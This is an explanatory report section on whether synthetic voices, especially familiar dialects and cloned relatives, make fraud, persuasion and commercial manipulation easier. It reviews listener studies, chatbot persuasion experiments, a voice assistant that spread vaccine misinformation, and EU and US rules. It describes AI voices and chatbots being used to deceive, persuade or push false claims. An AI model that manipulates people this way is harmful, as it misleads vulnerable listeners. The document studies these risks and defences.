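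The objection is a good reason to reject a permanent rule for all dialects, but a weaker reason to reject a temporary limit based on measured accuracy. If the dialect version scored 85% on questions about medicines and the standard version scored 95%, the dialect version would make three times as many mistakes. A developer who released it without telling anyone would be giving dialect speakers a worse service. She could withhold its answers about medicines until the gap closed, explain why, and offer callers a pharmacist who speaks the dialect. She should also withhold the standard version's answers if they were not accurate enough.

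## Whether familiar voices make manipulation easier

A developer who tells users that the dialect version makes more mistakes gives up trust that its answers don't yet deserve, but others would gladly accept undeserved trust. A fraudster might imitate the daughter of the woman in Upper Austria and ask the woman for money. A persuader, such as a campaigner or a seller of dubious supplements, might phone her in Bavarian without pretending to be anyone she knows. The company behind her assistant might choose whichever voice keeps her talking or buying.

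A fraudster succeeds only if the listener mistakes one person for another. Someone trying to persuade her needs the dialect to make the message more convincing. A company can profit from an effect too small for any one customer to notice.

### Imitating someone the listener knows

Speech software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, cheaply and without requiring special skill from the user. It can also generate voices that belong to no real person, or change a speaker's accent during a live call.

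In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each. They also generated 40 generic voices, which copied no one but matched the 40 people in gender and accent. One group of 50 British listeners heard the human and generic voices, and another 50 heard the human voices and the clones. The listeners rated the voices' trustworthiness from 0 to 100 before they learned that some were artificial, and later judged which ones were human.

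| Comparison | Trust in AI voices | Trust in human voices | AI voices judged human | Human voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI voices and human voices | 57.9 | 53.8 | 41% | 81% |
| Clones and human voices | 58.9 | 57.1 | 58% | 62% |

Generic voices and clones both led in trustworthiness, but only the generic voices' lead was statistically significant, and even that lead was small. The same human recordings scored 53.8 with one group and 57.1 with the other, so changing the audience and the other voices in the set moved the ratings by nearly as much as that lead.

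Whether listeners could tell which voices were human matters more for fraud. They could barely distinguish cloned voices from real ones. In a follow-up that mixed all three kinds of voice, they judged 70% of cloned voices and 72% of real voices to be human.

However, these were clones of strangers, so listeners couldn't notice when a clone sounded unlike the person it copied. Lavan and colleagues report from earlier work that listeners' opinions of a clone depend on how good the likeness is when they know the person or the voice is their own. Jaggy and colleagues found slightly higher trust for voices resembling the listener's, but this may therefore not extend to a poor clone of the listener's own voice. A clone of a daughter's voice should also be less likely to fool her mother than a stranger, at least when the mother is calm. She would probably compare the voices less carefully if her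 "daughter" were crying on a bad line.

In a side result, the British listeners thought voices with British accents sounded more real and were more likely to be human than voices with American accents. This was broadly true whether the voices were real or artificial. A familiar accent may make people readier to believe that any voice is human, without making them better or worse at telling artificial voices from real ones. That would still help a fraudster using an artificial voice.

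People also do badly at detecting synthetic speech when they know to listen for it. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to mark the artificial parts of 20 clips. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were a mixture. The listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips, although their average confidence was 71.5%.

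The 8.3% is the share of the synthetic speech that listeners marked, not the share of listeners who noticed anything wrong. Marks were counted in slices of a fifth of a second, so someone who flagged one odd word in a fake clip scored close to zero. Listeners marked 3.6% of the genuine speech. When the researchers pooled the marks, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic. Listeners also rated synthetic speech lower for quality. They seem to have sensed that something was off without realising how much of the speech was fake, and someone who feels only vaguely uneasy may still do what a caller asks.

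Erscoi and Kinnunen cite a news report about a woman who lost $15,000 after someone cloned her daughter's voice. A fraud like this exploits trust in one particular person, and that trust may be entirely reasonable. Given these results, training people to listen for fakes is unlikely to protect them. Hanging up and calling the daughter on a number the mother already has is safer, because it works however good the clone is.

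### Speaking the listener's dialect

Swindlers exploited shared identity long before AI. American regulators call it affinity fraud when someone uses a shared religion, ethnicity or profession to win investors' trust. Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, found many victims through Jewish charities and social circles. But he and his victims also shared friends and institutions, so we can learn little from the case about the effect of sounding alike.

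Reported frauds using AI voices tend to involve imitations of relatives, bosses or officials. A documented fraud that succeeded because of a synthetic dialect is hard to find. Perhaps few criminals have tried using one, or perhaps victims and police don't think to record the caller's accent.

The technology may also have held them back. The tool that Lavan and colleagues used to invent voices, in or before October 2024, offered only a few broad accents, including one labelled just "African". Language models still perform poorly on small dialects such as that of Mainz. A fraudster who imitated Bavarian badly in Upper Austria might do worse than one who spoke standard German.

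Cheap automated calls probably matter more to scammers than a convincing dialect. In an invented example, a scam earns €500 from one call in every 1,000, an average of 50 cents a call. A human caller who costs €2 a call loses money, while software that costs 5 cents a call makes a profit of 45 cents. If the local dialect raised the success rate from 1 to 1.2 in 1,000, the average call would earn another 10 cents, still too little to cover a human caller. Over a million calls, though, the dialect would add 200 victims to the original 1,000.

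No recent experiment appears to have tested whether a synthetic voice is more persuasive when it speaks the listener's own dialect. The closest evidence comes from written text and suggests the opposite effect, since speakers of African American English accepted slightly fewer suggestions written in their own sociolect. Researchers have more thoroughly studied other ways of adapting a message to its audience.

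In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then discussed it in writing with a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The chatbot used the same arguments with everyone. With some people it was warm, adding greetings, praise and emojis. With some it was contextualized, explaining the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies. Others got both treatments or neither.

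Neither warmth nor contextualization significantly affected trust in the chatbot. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot had only one of these features, confidence fell about seven points less than with the plain chatbot. A chatbot with both features persuaded people about as well as the plain one.

The plain chatbot was already persuasive. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Some people might have changed their minds without a chatbot, and the study had no control group to measure how many. But they probably would not have shifted so heavily toward the chatbot's position.

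These results count against the idea that AI persuades people mainly by seeming familiar. A persuader whose arguments are good, or sound good, may gain little from adding a dialect. However, the cues were clumsy. The contextualized chatbot told people it was basing its explanation on their background, and the researchers suggest that tailoring and praise may have revealed an intention to persuade. A dialect voice can be less obvious. The budget was also imaginary, so nobody lost anything by deciding badly.

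Other research on personalization has had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues describe a study of 77,000 people in which personalization did not make AI more persuasive about politics, and another in which a personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans. They also point out that one well-known experiment personalized every conversation, so it had no non-personalized chatbot for comparison. Its results could have come from the arguments alone.

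### A matched voice that gives false information

Eugene Snyder and three colleagues combined a matched voice with misinformation in *Busting the one voice fits all myth*. Their 401 participants heard a voice assistant answer questions about COVID-19 with false information, including about who should not get the vaccine. The researchers varied how extroverted the voice sounded, not its dialect. They assigned one group voices at random and let another choose from five. They also assigned a third group voices at random, but told each participant that the voice matched their personality.

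NJIT, the New Jersey university where Snyder works, reports that 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants (38%) said afterwards that they would get vaccinated. The paper's abstract links this 38% with automatic matching, but the figure includes participants regardless of which assistant they heard, so it does not measure the effect of matching. Of the 41, 25 had heard an assistant with a personality like their own. NJIT adds that half of the unvaccinated people in the matched condition changed their minds.

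If the 25 people and the 50% refer to the same group, the comparison looks like this:

| Assistant's personality | Unvaccinated participants | Said they would get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the participant's | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Not similar | 58 | 16 (28%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40, so matching may have had a large effect or hardly any.

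The two universities behind the study describe its result differently. NJIT presents it partly as a warning, quoting Snyder as saying that voice assistants can "easily alter" how people see information. Penn State's account, in Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined*, presents it as a way to help people resist misinformation. The abstract supports Penn State's reading, since it also mentions resistance. But the summary above Penn State's account wrongly attributes the whole 38% to assistants that resembled the user. The two accounts also differ on whether the extroverted voices were higher or lower in pitch.

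"Changed their minds" may also be too strong, because some unvaccinated participants may have been planning to get vaccinated all along. Participants gave their vaccination status at the start, according to NJIT, and answered questions about their attitudes to the vaccines at the end, according to Penn State.

S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author at Penn State, thinks people listened more carefully to a voice like their own and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. They may instead have disliked being targeted and resisted whatever the assistant told them. Careful listening should reduce belief in false claims but not in true ones, while general resistance should reduce belief in both. The assistant gave everyone misinformation, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. If people resisted everything, a matched voice would also do harm by making them less likely to believe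 sound advice.

Sundar had expected people to believe a similar assistant more, and wants the study replicated before anyone acts on it. This caution seems right, especially because Hackney and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted agents more when the agents' personality fitted their expectations. By contrast, Snyder's participants found a similar-seeming assistant more credible if they had chosen its voice themselves. If choosing a voice makes users less wary, a manipulator might do better to let them choose than to match the voice to them automatically.

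### Tuning a voice to keep users or sell to them

A company can vary many features of a voice besides accent, including speed and pitch. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic female Mandarin voices on 36 young Chinese adults. In one task, participants chose between products or between pieces of information, and the researchers changed the voice presenting the option they wanted people to pick. A slow, low-pitched authoritative voice raised the share who picked the target product from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%. When people chose between pieces of information, the authoritative voice raised the share who picked the false one from 22.7% to 77.3%.

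The paper describes the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%. Those percentages match 1 and 21 people out of 34, so the huge figure seems to depend on a single person who picked the product when the voice was neutral. The starting rates for false information also ranged from 22.7% to 34.8%, although the voice was neutral each time. The effects are probably real, but these results don't justify expecting them to be this large elsewhere.

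The target option also seems to have stood out because the voice stayed neutral for the others. No product would stand out if an assistant read them all in Bavarian, but switching to Bavarian only for the most profitable one might attract attention whether or not the customer liked the dialect.

A friendly voice raised people's intention to buy from 2.88 to 3.23 out of 7, but lowered their trust in false factual claims from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant said that overly friendly voices sounded like sales pitches. This fits the view that people trust speakers who sound the way they expect an expert to sound. If dialect has the same effect as friendliness, it might help a company sell jam to the woman in Upper Austria but not convince her that a cough syrup is safe.

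Companies can test voices on far more people than a small study includes. Suppose 2.0% of customers buy something after hearing a standard voice and 2.1% after hearing a dialect voice. A laboratory experiment would almost certainly miss this difference, but a company that tried each voice on 500,000 customers would find a gap about three and a half times its standard error. The dialect voice would bring in 1,000 extra sales per million customers, so even an accent effect as small as the one in the investment game could be worth exploiting.

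The company would not need to know why the dialect worked or whether the extra purchases suited the customers. Sales figures would look the same whether the voice led people to accept good recommendations they had been wrong to ignore or bad ones they should have rejected. To find out whether the voice caused overreliance, the company would have to check whether the purchases suited the customers, which it has no commercial reason to do.

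### Rules in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann notes in *Prohibited AI practices* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that the ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must be meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29* includes harm to health and to financial interests. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

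According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban give an example very close to the fake daughter, in which a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative, causing scams and significant harm. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion but explains the system's objectives and how it works. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* adds that the ban covers AI designs that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A Bavarian voice that advertises jam is probably lawful, but the same voice would be much harder to defend if it hid its purpose and led pensioners to put their savings into a worthless investment.

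Other parts of the Act require disclosure. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the delay does not affect the transparency rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and voice assistants have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* describes the Commission's guidelines on these rules. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, which would help the woman if a supplement seller's agent phoned her. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough.

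Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must generally label it, and a voluntary code of practice calls for an audible disclaimer on audio-only deepfakes. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers have until 2 December 2026 to add these marks if their systems were on the market before August.

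It is less clear whether an invented neighbour with a Bavarian accent counts as a deepfake. The law firm Stephenson Harwood defines a deepfake as resembling an existing person, object, place, entity or event. Paul, Weiss says the subject need only be plausibly real, which could include a convincing local who does not exist. Either way, these disclosure rules do not require a company to tell customers that it chose a dialect because the dialect sells more.

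In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they do for recorded messages. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary. The ruling applies to voices with any accent, but it concerns calls that people receive, so it would not cover an assistant that someone opens on their own phone.

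Developers' rules have mostly protected individuals. When OpenAI announced its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, in March 2024, it required companies testing the tool to get the original speaker's informed consent and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. A consent rule could protect the daughter if the fraudster's software enforced it. It would not work for a dialect such as Bavarian, because no single speaker can give or refuse consent for everyone else who speaks it.

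### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

There is little direct evidence on whether people trust a familiar voice less once they know it is synthetic. Lavan and colleagues told listeners about the AI voices only after collecting the trust ratings. Erscoi and Kinnunen tested a label saying that a clip came from a verified source, which they attached at random to real and fake speech. The label had no significant overall effect on how well people detected the fakes. A reassuring label may work quite differently from a warning.

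Some experiments show that people can still be influenced considerably when they know they are dealing with a machine. Yazan and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and more than half of those who had approved the budget still changed their decision. Nass and Lee's listeners heard clearly artificial speech, yet the voice's personality affected their opinion of the book reviews. Neither experiment had a comparison group that believed it was dealing with a person, so disclosure may still have reduced the effect.

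The effect of telling listeners that a voice is software probably depends on why they trust it. If a woman in Upper Austria trusts a Bavarian speaker because he seems to be a neighbour, learning that he is software should remove much of that trust. If she believes the voice because it is easy to follow, the disclosure should change little. If she thinks machines ought to speak standard German, the disclosure could make the dialect seem odd and lower her trust further.

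A fraudster using a synthetic voice to pose as a woman's daughter will not disclose that the voice is fake, because doing so would end the fraud. A machine-readable mark does not depend on the caller's honesty in the same way, if the software adds it automatically and the fraudster cannot remove it. The mother cannot hear the mark, so it will protect her only if it remains detectable after passing through the phone line and her phone or network checks for it before she answers.
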